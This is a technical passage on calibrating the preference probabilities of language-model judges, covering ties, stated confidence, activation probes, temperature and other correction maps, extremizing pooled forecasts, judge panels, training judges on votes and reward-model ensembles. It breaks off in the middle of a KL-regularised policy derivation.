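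*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) compared how much a model's ratings vary across repeated samples with how much ratings vary between people. Each of its 210 items asked how likely one everyday event was to follow from another, such as heavy traffic after an accident. Between 25 and 30 people rated each item from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated each item 30 times. Gemini 3's ratings varied less than people's on every item, and the other models' ratings varied less on almost every item. Asking the models to adopt personas helped only a little, and at higher temperatures they often produced endless random text before their ratings varied as much as people's. Pooling all eight models brought the spread of ratings closer to the human one, but a second group of people matched it much better. The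 study measured likelihood ratings rather than preferences, but it shows that repeated sampling can badly understate human disagreement.

Comparisons of written work show a similar gap. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers and a panel of language model judges compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a reasoning model and one from a model without reasoning training. The judges scored each story separately, and the higher score won. They favoured the reasoning model in 98% of pairs, while it received 55% of the readers' votes. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a model that won a narrow majority of votes on every pair would also win 100% of pairs. But on the DeepSeek stories, the reasoning model won 95% of pairs with the judges despite getting only 43% of the readers' votes.

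Using several different judges adds less variety than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on questions about what a sentence implies, with 100 human labels for each. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. Asking the judges to reason first didn't remove the problem.

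Newer judges also agree with each other more than people do. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rated how comprehensive a set of legal analyses was. Agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the human raters, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had judges and people compare research ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict 82% of the time, compared with 44% for two people. Most of that difference came from ties, since people directly contradicted each other in only about 10% of comparisons. How a method handles ties can therefore strongly affect the probability it produces.

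### Fitting a model to the pattern of votes

Dadkhahi and colleagues use labelled examples to learn how far to trust a judge's votes, including its ties. Suppose $n$ samples give $c_+$ votes for A, $c_-$ for B and $c_0$ ties. They compute two numbers, one for the margin between the responses and one for how common ties are:

$$s = \tfrac12\log\frac{c_+ + 1}{c_- + 1}, \qquad t = \log\frac{c_0+1}{n+1}.$$

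They feed these into an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that the statistician Roger Davidson proposed in 1970 to allow ties:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta s}}{Z}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{e^{-\beta s}}{Z}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{e^{\eta_0+\gamma t}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the three probabilities add up to 1. The coefficient $\beta$ here has nothing to do with KL strength. It sets how much the margin counts, while $\eta_0$ sets the general rate of ties and $\gamma$ sets how much the judge's own ties affect it. A proper score for ordered outcomes determines all three from a small labelled set.

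If we ignore ties, the log-odds of A over B are $\beta\log\big((c_++1)/(c_-+1)\big)$. When $\beta$ is 1, seven votes to three gives A a probability of 0.67, close to the raw share of 0.7. If the judge's votes are too one-sided compared with the labels, the fitted $\beta$ will be smaller, and a value of 0.58 would lower that probability to 0.60. Adding 1 to each count keeps the log-odds finite, so ten votes to none gives 0.92 when $\beta$ is 1, rather than the raw share of 1. A majority vote would treat 5–4 and 9–0 as the same result.

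Allowing ties also reduces position bias. On 336 pairs of translations that people had called equal, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first translation 14.5 percentage points more often than the second when it had to pick a winner. When it could call a tie, the difference fell to 3.1 points. But its tie rate ranged from 12% to 38% across three similar prompts, so the coefficients must be refitted whenever the prompt changes.

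Dadkhahi and colleagues scored final verdicts as −1, 0 or 1 and measured their average distance from the correct label. With 12 samples from Gemini 2.5 Flash, majority voting had an error of 0.65 on the factual accuracy questions in RewardBench 2, and their method lowered it to 0.45. On Chinese-to-English translation, the error fell only from 0.53 to 0.50. This error measures the quality of the verdicts rather than the calibration of the probabilities. For translations, each label was the majority verdict of six human ratings, so the fitted probability estimates what a panel would decide rather than the share of people who prefer A.

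### Asking the judge how sure it is

A reasoning judge can also state its confidence along with its verdict, which takes only one sample. This stated confidence may reflect uncertainty that the final token's probability misses. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread across its reasoning, so the answer token's probability reflects only a small part of it. In four of seven tests on reasoning models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did, although token probabilities consistently did better in models without reasoning.

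*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han et al., 2026) tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, whose pairs each contain a correct response and a subtly wrong one. It compared the judges' stated confidence, their vote shares across ten sampled verdicts and the probability of the answer token. Most judges were overconfident. For GPT-4o, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.39 for stated confidence, 0.47 for vote shares and 0.45 for token probabilities.

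Reasoning models had some of the lowest calibration errors, mainly because they were right more often. DeepSeek-V3's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.36, with 50% accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, had an ECE of 0.12, with 77% accuracy. If both were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 0.86 and 0.89, so R1 was slightly more confident. On pairs where people disagree, better reasoning can't raise agreement with individual votes in the same way, so confidence near 0.9 would be far too high.

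The size of the errors in this study is also uncertain. Mistral-Nemo was right on only 20% of pairs, while guessing would give 50%. The scoring may have counted ties, or verdicts that changed with the order of the two responses, as wrong. That would inflate the calibration errors, and it could explain why Llama-3.3-70B had an ECE of 0.47 here when Radharapu and colleagues measured 0.15 for a Llama judge of the same size on the same benchmark.

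Tian and colleagues propose a measure that includes only verdicts with very high or very low confidence and gives higher scores to judges that are accurate on many of them. This is useful to a company deciding which verdicts to accept automatically, but it can't be used to check whether a probability of 0.60 is right. They also propose having another model read several judges' verdicts and explanations and then make the final decision.

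More reasoning doesn't reliably improve stated confidence. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5's Brier score on its own answers fell from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at high effort. Part of the initial improvement may come from more correct answers. It also matters when the model states its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before reasoning estimates whether the model can solve the problem, while confidence afterwards estimates whether this particular solution is right. A judge's confidence before reasoning is therefore an average over all the analyses it might write, while its confidence afterwards applies only to the one it wrote.

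For preference training, a more useful question is what share of people would prefer response A. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate how people's labels were split in five datasets with several human labels per item, including preferences between chatbot responses. On items where people were closely divided, the models' stated estimates were, in 98% of comparisons, closer to the actual split than estimates calculated from ten sampled verdicts.

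But models trained with reinforcement learning to reason about problems with checkable answers did worse on these divided items than similar models without that training, winning only 18% of the comparisons. Making them reason for longer rarely helped. Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step did help, so the training seems to be a bigger problem than the reasoning. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples and found that the reasoning-trained models usually assumed everyone would apply the labelling guidelines the same way, while the others considered how people's backgrounds differ.

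Even the better predictions were poor on closely divided chatbot preferences. The average gap between the stated and true shares was 0.27 for ordinary models answering directly, 0.20 when they reasoned first and 0.24 for the reasoning-trained models. Every pair in this group had a true share between one third and two thirds, so always answering 50% would have given a gap of at most 0.17. The models weren't told that these pairs were selected for disagreement, but a judge that could detect disagreement would have given answers closer to 50%.

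### Probes that read the judge's activations

Radharapu and colleagues left the judge unchanged and trained probes to predict whether its verdict was correct. A probe is a small linear model that takes a judge's internal activations as input and outputs a number. The judge wrote its reasoning, including any doubts, and then gave its verdict. The probe's input was the activations at the last token, usually from a middle layer. Training minimised the Brier score between the probe's output and a label, which was 1 if the verdict matched the dataset's answer and 0 if it didn't.

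The training data came from about 10,000 human preference pairs and 13,000 pairs with a correct answer. The six main judges were two Llama models, a Qwen model and a version of each with further training to reason before judging, called J1. Radharapu and colleagues compared the probes with stated confidence and with the share of ten sampled verdicts that agreed with the majority. The table shows the ECE of each method on human preferences and on RewardBench, an easier benchmark that the probes hadn't trained on:

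| Judge | Preferences: stated | Preferences: votes | Preferences: probe | RewardBench: stated | RewardBench: votes | RewardBench: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.166 | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.066 | 0.007 | 0.075 | 0.190 |
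| J1 Llama 70B | 0.120 | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.140 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.195 | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.249 | 0.128 |

On human preferences, probes had the lowest error for all four Llama judges. For the two Qwen judges, vote shares had slightly lower error but needed about ten times as much computation. Vote-share errors also varied the most, from 0.065 to 0.310. After the small Llama judge was trained to reason, its vote-share error more than doubled, which would be expected if its samples now agreed more often. The same training had little effect on the other two models. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the probe's error was only a little lower, at 0.171 compared with 0.193 for vote shares and 0.223 for stated confidence.

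On RewardBench, the probes were worse than stated confidence for every judge in the table and worse than vote shares for all but one. They had learned each judge's error rate from harder pairs. If a judge is right on 70% of the training pairs and 90% of the pairs in an easier benchmark, a probe that outputs about 0.7 will underestimate the judge's accuracy on that benchmark.

Much of the probes' advantage seems to come from matching average confidence to average accuracy, rather than from separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, a correct verdict had a higher probe output than a wrong one 52% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge, where chance is 50%. The range was 47% to 69% for stated confidence and 44% to 64% for a standard measure based on token probabilities. A probe with low ECE can therefore still be a poor guide to which preferences to weight more heavily in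 training.

A probe's estimate also depends on which analysis the judge happened to write. It might give the verdict a 0.65 chance of matching the label after an analysis that favours A, and a 0.55 chance after one that favours B. The probabilities for A are then 0.65 and 0.45. These are much closer together than 0.99 and 0.01, but a single run still doesn't give a stable preference probability.

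These probes predict whether the verdict matches a recorded answer, not what share of people agree with it. As with reward models, the two are equal on average only if each label is one randomly chosen person's vote. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) instead adjusts a judge's activations to move its rating probabilities towards the distribution of human ratings. It reads those probabilities directly from the rating tokens, without any written reasoning, and needs several human ratings per item to define that distribution.

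## Correcting the probabilities

The loan judge gives response A a probability of 0.97 when 60% of people prefer it. If the judge exaggerates its log-odds in a similar way on most pairs, a developer can correct its probabilities without retraining the judge. The developer can collect human votes on a few hundred other pairs and use them to fit a function that turns each of the judge's probabilities into a more accurate one. Developers can also combine several judges, discard doubtful verdicts, or train the judge itself on votes.

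### Four correction maps

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. It takes the log-odds of the stated probability $p$, written $z = \log(p/(1-p))$, and divides them by a constant $T$, the temperature:

$$q = \sigma(z/T).$$

A probability of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by a temperature of 2.5 gives 1.18, which the logistic function converts to 0.76. Temperatures above 1 move probabilities towards 0.5, and temperatures below 1 move them towards 0 or 1.

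Three other maps are more flexible:

| Map | Corrected probability | What the votes have to determine |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $\sigma(z/T)$ | one number |
| Platt scaling | $\sigma(az+b)$ | two numbers |
| Beta calibration | $\sigma(a\log p + b\log(1-p) + c)$ | three numbers |
| Isotonic regression | a step function of $p$ that never falls | the height of every step |

Platt scaling can both rescale the log-odds and shift them all in one direction. Beta calibration can also correct probabilities near 1 differently from those near 0. Platt scaling is the special case of beta calibration in which $b=-a$ (Li, 2026, *Calibrate, Don't Curate*). Isotonic regression, which replaces bins in some reliability diagrams, assumes only that a higher stated probability shouldn't receive a lower corrected one.

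For the first three maps, the usual method is to choose the numbers that minimise log loss on votes the judge hasn't trained on. For temperature scaling, the best $T$ satisfies

$$\sum_i \big(\sigma(z_i/T) - y_i\big)\,z_i = 0,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if A won the vote and 0 otherwise. A converged reward model already meets this condition on its own training data, but it may not on new pairs, and a judge that has never trained on votes has no reason to meet it anywhere.

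One vote per pair is enough because the map pools votes across pairs. The type of label matters more than the number of votes per pair because it determines what the corrected probability means, as it does for a reward model.

The number of votes a developer needs depends on the map. Suppose a judge gives its preferred response 0.95 on every pair, and the right temperature is 2.5. With 100 votes, an estimate off by one standard error would put the corrected probability at 0.72 or 0.80 instead of 0.76. With 400 votes, the range would be 0.74 to 0.78. Temperature scaling uses every vote to estimate one number. Isotonic regression estimates each step from the votes near it, so ten steps, each about as precise as the 100-vote estimate, would take about 1,000 votes. Isotonic regression can also output exactly 0 or 1. If A won all ten of the pairs with the highest stated probabilities, the top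 step would be 1, and its log-odds would be infinite.

### Treating A and B alike

The response labels A and B are arbitrary, so swapping them should swap the corrected probabilities too. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, writes this requirement as $m(-z) = 1 - m(z)$, where $m$ is the correction map and $z$ is a signal that changes sign when the responses swap. Setting $z$ to zero gives $m(0) = 0.5$, so the correction can't create a preference when the judge has none.

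Platt scaling breaks this rule unless $b$ is zero. With $a=0.4$ and $b=0.2$, a stated probability of 0.95 for A becomes 0.80. If the developer had swapped the labels on the two responses, the input would have been 0.05 and the output 0.27. The two responses' chances of winning, 0.80 and 0.27, would then add up to 1.07. A judge's 0.50 would become 0.55 for whichever response was labelled A.

Beta calibration has even more freedom to treat the letters differently. For its outputs at $p$ and $1-p$ to add up to 1, the parameters must satisfy

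$$(a+b)\log\big(p(1-p)\big) + 2c = 0$$

for every $p$, which requires $b=-a$ and $c=0$. What remains is $\sigma(az)$, or temperature scaling with $T=1/a$. Temperature scaling is therefore the only version of the three parametric maps that treats A and B alike. Isotonic regression can meet the requirement if the developer enters each vote twice, once as recorded and once with the letters swapped, although the copies don't count as extra evidence.

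The constant $b$ is useful when the letters A and B carry information, such as when A is always the response the judge saw first. Then $b$ can correct for the judge's average position bias, like the "home advantage" of Fathullah and Gales. If the developer has averaged the judge's log-odds over both orders, any constant bonus for position has already cancelled, and $b$ should be zero.

### From judge scores to Elo ratings

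In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) fitted a symmetric correction to human votes from Chatbot Arena. Eight judges each compared about 25,000 pairs of responses from 55 language models. Each judge rated both responses from 1 to 10 on six criteria, with the responses shown in both orders, and Kargi and Salinas averaged the differences into a score gap $s$. They set the preference probability to $\sigma(\beta s)$ and chose the $\beta$ that best fitted the human votes, leaving out ties. This $\beta$ is an inverse temperature and is unrelated to KL strength.

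The fitted values of $\beta$ ranged from 0.36 to 0.60, so every judge's raw gaps were too large to serve as log-odds. For Qwen3-32B, correcting the gaps with a $\beta$ of 0.50 reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.14 to 0.03. At that judge's average gap of about 1.5 points, the correction lowers the probability from 0.82 to 0.68.

Kargi and Salinas then used the corrected probabilities to estimate each model's Elo rating, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Ratings based on the judges' hard verdicts differed from ratings based on human votes by 45.9 points on average. With corrected probabilities, the average difference was 17.9 points. Between two evenly matched models, errors of those sizes would shift the predicted win rate by 6.6 and 2.6 percentage points. The order of the models barely changed.

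Hard verdicts exaggerate the ratings because a narrow win counts as much as a decisive one. If one model beats another by a single point on every prompt, hard verdicts give it a 100% win rate. With a $\beta$ of 0.50, the corrected win rate is 62%.

These results are good evidence that one number can fix the overall scale of a judge's preferences. But a rating averages over hundreds of pairs, so errors on individual pairs can cancel. When a judge and a human voter both picked a winner, they agreed only 72% to 78% of the time. The correction also failed for some Qwen judges when Kargi and Salinas applied it to other collections of votes.

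### What a single map leaves uncorrected

A map that preserves order can't fix a wrong ranking. If a judge gives response A a 0.95 probability of being preferred, but only 40% of people prefer it, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the probability to 0.76. That is closer to 0.4, but no temperature would bring it below 0.5.

A map can improve the reliability of a judge's probabilities but not their resolution, because it cannot restore distinctions that the judge never made. Sood reanalysed a public dataset in which GPT-4.1-nano scored 480 responses and GPT-5 supplied the reference scores. GPT-4.1-nano gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the responses. In a separate set of 49 pairs of responses to the same prompt, its scores tied in 47% of pairs, and a symmetric map has to give every tie a probability of 0.5. Sood also fitted a symmetric logistic map to all pairs from the 480 responses that had different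 reference scores. The Brier score was 0.223, only slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. These pairs mostly compared answers to different prompts, and the reference was another model rather than human votes, but the limit would be the same with human labels.

Errors that differ by topic or length also survive. In the earlier example of coding and advice pairs, the judge states 0.7 for both kinds, so a single map gives both the same corrected probability. Sood's remedy is to let the map depend on features of the pair as well as on the judge's output. A simple version is

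$$q = \sigma\big(a_t\,z + \gamma\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big),$$

where $a_t$ is a separate scale for each topic $t$, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the responses, and $\gamma$ corrects a bias towards length. The two features enter in different ways because of the symmetry requirement. The length difference changes sign when the responses swap, so the map can add it directly. The topic doesn't change, so a constant for coding would favour whichever response had the letter A on every coding pair.

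Suppose the scale for a topic is 0.6, and $\gamma$ is −0.5 for every hundred words. A judge's probability of 0.80 for response A becomes 0.58 if A is a hundred words longer than B, and 0.79 if A is a hundred words shorter. Temperature scaling would give both pairs the same probability. This correction is more accurate but needs more votes, because each topic must have enough to estimate its own scale. A developer also has to know which features matter, and a bias towards flattery, for example, is harder to measure than a bias towards length.

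### When to push an average outwards

Most of the corrections so far reduce confidence, but research on pooled forecasts often recommends increasing it. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates why with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip of it come up heads. Each correctly gives a 2/3 probability that the coin has two heads. If they saw the same flip, the pooled probability should still be 2/3. If they saw separate flips, it should be 4/5. Averaging their forecasts gives 2/3 either way, which is too close to 1/2 when they saw separate flips.

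The same thing happens whenever calibrated forecasters have different information. Suppose forecaster $i$ states $p_i$, and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Calibration implies that the covariance between $y$ and $p_i$ equals the variance of $p_i$. If we plot outcomes against the average forecast $\bar p$, the slope of the best-fitting line is therefore

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,\bar p)}{\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)} = \frac{\text{average of } \mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)} \ge 1.$$

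Averaging cancels some of the differences between forecasters, so the average varies less than the individual forecasts typically do. The slope equals 1 only if the forecasts always move together. Otherwise, outcomes are more extreme than the average forecast suggests.

Forecasting researchers correct this by extremizing, which means moving the average towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. In the coin example, doubling the average log-odds turns 2/3 into 4/5. Satopää and colleagues describe earlier extremizing, including work by Baron and colleagues in 2014, as largely ad hoc. Their own model derives the amount from how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the practical rule that forecasts need little extremizing when they come from people who work closely together and a lot when they come from very different sources.

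Language model judges often break both assumptions behind extremizing. They read the same two responses, and many are overconfident to begin with. Suppose each of $k$ judges has a calibration slope of $s$ on its own, where 1 is correct and lower values mean overconfidence. If their probabilities vary equally and have an average correlation of $r$, the slope for their average is

$$\frac{s\,k}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

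If nine judges each have a slope of 0.4 and their correlation is 0.8, their average has a slope of 0.49, so it is still overconfident and needs to move towards 0.5. If the correlation is 0.2, the slope is 1.38, and the average needs to move away from 0.5 even though each judge is overconfident. The formula looks like the one Kohli used to count effective votes, but here $r$ is the correlation between the judges' probabilities, not between their errors. A developer doesn't have to know $s$ or $r$ in advance, because fitting a temperature to the average on human votes will show which way to move it.

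More judges can't settle a matter of taste the way more flips eventually show which coin it is. If 60% of people prefer A, the best possible forecast of a random person's vote is 0.60. Ten perfect judges would all give that forecast, so their agreement would be no reason to raise it.

### Full panels of judges

Extremizing starts from an average. A more aggressive method adds up the evidence from each verdict as if the verdicts were independent. A judge that is right 70% of the time adds 0.85 to the log-odds of the response it picks. If nine such judges all pick A, the total is 7.6, or a probability of 0.9995. Kohli's nine judges provided only about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges, which would give a total of 1.9 and a probability of 0.87. The first total is therefore about four times too large, and dividing it by a temperature of about 4 would correct it.

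Li applied this method to benchmarks with known answers, estimating each judge's accuracy from half of the pairs and testing on the rest. The pooled probabilities were badly overconfident. On JudgeBench, a panel of 38 judges gave 87% of the pairs a confidence of at least 0.9 but was right on only 78% of those. Its log loss was 1.22, compared with 0.50 for a panel of the three most accurate judges and 0.69 for always giving a probability of 0.5.

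Li's main conclusion is still that developers should keep every judge and correct the pooled result. The theoretical argument is sound, because an ideal predictor can ignore any vote that doesn't help, so extra votes can't worsen its expected Brier score or log loss. Even a judge that is right only 30% of the time is useful, since its reversed verdicts are right 70% of the time.

The experimental support is much weaker than it looks. After beta calibration, the full panel's log loss on JudgeBench fell to 0.016, slightly below the 0.019 for the best three or five judges. But in a breakdown of the same method, adding beta calibration raised accuracy from 74% to 99.9%. A correction that treats A and B alike can't change any verdicts, so it can't change accuracy. The data probably always coded the correct response as 1, which would let a map with a free constant learn to output 1 regardless of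 the votes. Simple majority voting also rose from 70% to 100%, which fits this explanation.

Temperature scaling has no constant term, so it can't exploit such a pattern. It lowered the full panel's log loss from 1.22 to about 0.55 on JudgeBench and from 0.41 to 0.23 on RewardBench. A panel of the three best judges had losses of 0.50 and 0.20, respectively, without correction. On this evidence, rescaling a large panel helps a great deal, but a small panel of accurate judges is at least as good. This doesn't contradict the theory, because adding up verdicts as if they were independent is far from ideal.

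### Limiting errors without estimating a probability

Some developers only need to know which verdicts they can accept. Conformal methods use labelled examples to guarantee an error rate, and Badshah and colleagues set the entropy limit for their judges this way. If the target error rate is 10%, each correct verdict that the limit admits counts as −0.1 and each wrong one as +0.9, and the total must be −1 or lower. If the limit admits 100 verdicts, nine can be wrong, because 8.1 − 9.1 = −1, but ten cannot. The threshold is −1 rather than 0 to allow for the possibility that the next verdict is wrong.

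The guarantee can leave few usable verdicts. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B could keep only 25% of its verdicts at a 10% error limit and 2% at a 5% limit. The guarantee also requires the labelled examples and the new pairs to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source in no particular order.

The guarantee described earlier covers the accepted verdicts as a group and gives no probability for any one pair. Another conformal method outputs a set of possible winners that contains the right one at least 90% of the time. If the set contains both responses, they could be equally likely to win, or one could be clearly more likely. Neither method's output can serve as a soft label or a reward difference.

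Kargi and Salinas apply conformal prediction to a quantity that suits it, the range of Elo ratings that a new model would probably get from human voters. With hard verdicts, a 90% interval was typically 132 to 261 points wide, depending on the judge. With corrected probabilities, it was 74 to 143 points wide. Correcting the probabilities therefore made the intervals more useful, but the correction was a separate step from conformal prediction.

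### Training a judge on votes

Unlike a correction map, which can only rescale a judge's outputs, training can also change which features of the responses affect its judgments. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to compare two responses and write the probability that people would prefer the second.

They compared the two ways of dividing 50,000 votes described earlier. They used supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, training the model to write the observed vote share, sometimes after an explanation. For 50,000 pairs with one vote each, they used reinforcement learning. The model wrote a probability $q$, and its reward was one minus the squared difference between $q$ and the vote (the Brier score). Another version used log loss and clipped probabilities at 0.001 and 0.999 so that a single vote couldn't produce an infinite penalty.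 In both versions, an answer without a readable probability received the lowest possible reward.

Earlier calculations showed how a reward for correct verdicts pushes a judge towards certainty. The Brier reward avoids this, and it also penalises answers that vary between attempts. If a share $p$ of people prefer a response, the expected reward is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (\bar q - p)^2 - \mathrm{Var}(q),$$

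where $\bar q$ is the average probability the judge writes for that pair, and $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ is how much its answer varies between attempts. On the loan pair, always writing 0.60 earns 0.76, but alternating between 0.97 and 0.23 earns only 0.62, although those answers also average 0.60. The best strategy is to write the true share every time, so a fully trained judge wouldn't need repeated samples.

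The test used 1,000 new pairs with ten votes each. Squared error is the gap between the judge's probability and the share of those ten votes, and agreement is how often the judge picked the majority's choice:

| Method | Gemma: squared error | Gemma: ECE | Gemma: agreement | Qwen: squared error | Qwen: ECE | Qwen: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, untrained | 0.116 | 0.129 | 81% | 0.178 | 0.210 | 74% |
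| The same after temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 81% | 0.117 | 0.153 | 74% |
| Stated probability after reasoning, untrained | 0.107 | 0.087 | 79% | 0.157 | 0.169 | 72% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83% | 0.114 | 0.134 | 83% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with reasoning | 0.103 | 0.111 | 82% | 0.103 | 0.110 | 81% |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87% | 0.089 | 0.102 | 86% |
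| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 85% | 0.119 | 0.147 | 82% |

For Gemma, temperature scaling, which fits a single number, gave a lower ECE than any kind of training and a lower squared error than every kind except reinforcement learning with the Brier reward. That training also improved Gemma's verdicts, raising agreement from 81% to 87%, which temperature scaling can't do. Qwen started out less accurate and more sensitive to the order of the responses, and training helped it more. With the Brier reward, the share of pairs on which its verdict stayed the same after swapping the responses rose from 65% to 90%.

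Li and colleagues also tried two corrections that shift the log-odds to remove an average preference for one answer. One barely changed Gemma's ECE and the other raised it to 0.160, so Gemma's main problem was the scale of its probabilities.

The ECE figures should be read with caution because Li and colleagues probably measured calibration against majority labels. If they had used individual votes, a judge's Brier score should exceed its squared error by the average disagreement among voters, which is the same for every method. For Gemma, the excess varied from 0.018 to 0.039 across methods. If ECE used majority labels too, a judge that stated the exact vote shares would look underconfident. Squared error is the better guide for preference training, but even the best average, 0.076, is large. It corresponds to a typical gap of 0.28 between the judge's probability and the vote share. Random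 variation in ten votes could account for at most 0.025 of the squared error, which would leave a typical gap of about 0.23.

Li and colleagues conclude that a judge learns more from many pairs with one vote each than from a few pairs with ten, because the prompts are more varied. Variety may explain the result, but the two groups were also trained with different losses. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the exact text of the target, so if the target is 0.6, putting probability on 0.7 is no better than putting it on 0.1. The Brier reward is higher for closer answers. Separating the two explanations would require running reinforcement learning on the 5,000 pairs. The log reward did worse than the Brier reward for both models, perhaps because its heavy penalties for confident mistakes made training unstable.

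A bigger limitation is that all these votes came from Gemini's simulated voters, whose disagreements may not resemble those of real people.

Li and colleagues tested the judges on PandaLM, which has about 1,000 comparisons, each labeled by three people. After training with the Brier reward, both models agreed with the human majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. On the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, Gemma matched GPT-4 at 0.62, but Qwen scored only 0.56. These tests measure only the judges' verdicts, and it is still unknown whether their probabilities match real preference rates. Three votes per pair would give only a rough estimate of those rates.

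### A judge trained on human verdicts

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) did use human labels. The judge had to decide which of two answers to a question about a short story was correct. It couldn't read the story, only arguments and quotations from language models that could. In some cases two models argued for opposite answers, and in others a single "consultant" argued for one answer, which was correct half the time.

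GPT-4-Turbo gave overconfident probabilities on this task when asked for them directly. It was also easy to persuade, agreeing with the consultant 72% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,611 transcripts, each with a human judge's verdict and confidence, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated on held-out transcripts.

The judge was fine-tuned to write its confidence as a number, but its best-calibrated probabilities came from the tokens for the debaters' names. Before fine-tuning, those probabilities had clustered near 0 and 1. Theory predicts this improvement, as it does for generative rankers fine-tuned on votes. This suggests that a modest number of human labels can correct a strong model's token probabilities.

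However, the result comes from a narrower task than judging preferences. Each story question had a correct answer, and only about 10% of the human verdicts were wrong, whereas people often split far more evenly on preferences.

### Matching an ensemble to the population

A developer can also represent disagreement with an ensemble of reward models that vote, so that no single model has to produce a probability. Halpern and colleagues call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for each pair of responses, the weighted share of models that favour response A over response B matches the share of people who do. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which averages over many pairs and so lets errors in opposite directions cancel.

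A small ensemble is enough in principle. Suppose each model copied the preferences of one randomly chosen person. With $k$ models, the expected squared error on a pair would be $p(1-p)/k$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer the first response. This is never more than $1/(4k)$, so twenty-five models would keep the expected squared error at or below 0.01, however large the population. Finding a good ensemble is harder because nobody observes all of one person's preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even from exact vote shares, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their practical method adds one reward model at a time, training each on the current ensemble's remaining errors.

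A developer can search for the best ensemble with only one vote per pair, because noise in the votes raises every ensemble's expected squared error by the same amount. To measure the actual error, the developer needs several votes on at least some pairs.

A calibrated ensemble might contain a reward model that encodes extreme views few people share. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing such outliers can worsen calibration only by a limited amount, but the guarantee is weak where people disagree a lot. To guarantee a squared error below 0.25, a level that always answering 0.5 would achieve, the theorem covers removing only models that disagree with people more than three times as often as the best possible model does. If the best model disagrees with 30% of votes, an outlier would have to disagree with more than 90% to be removed under this guarantee.

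Halpern and colleagues propose training a separate policy on each reward model, then choosing among the policies in proportion to the reward models' weights. Their definition of calibration depends only on how each model ranks the responses, so multiplying all of a model's scores by ten does not change the ensemble's calibration. But with the same KL strength, the policy trained on the multiplied scores would move much further from the reference policy.

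## Objectives that use log-odds: reward maximisation and soft-label DPO

When training uses log-odds, each preference probability determines how much the policy changes. A short derivation gives the amount and shows which errors a developer can remove by adjusting the KL strength.

### How far a label moves the policy

For one prompt, reward maximisation with a KL penalty chooses the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

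$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise this total. The derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$, which is $r(y) - \beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) - \beta$, must therefore be the same for every response. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the formula that Rafailov and colleagues start from:

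$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

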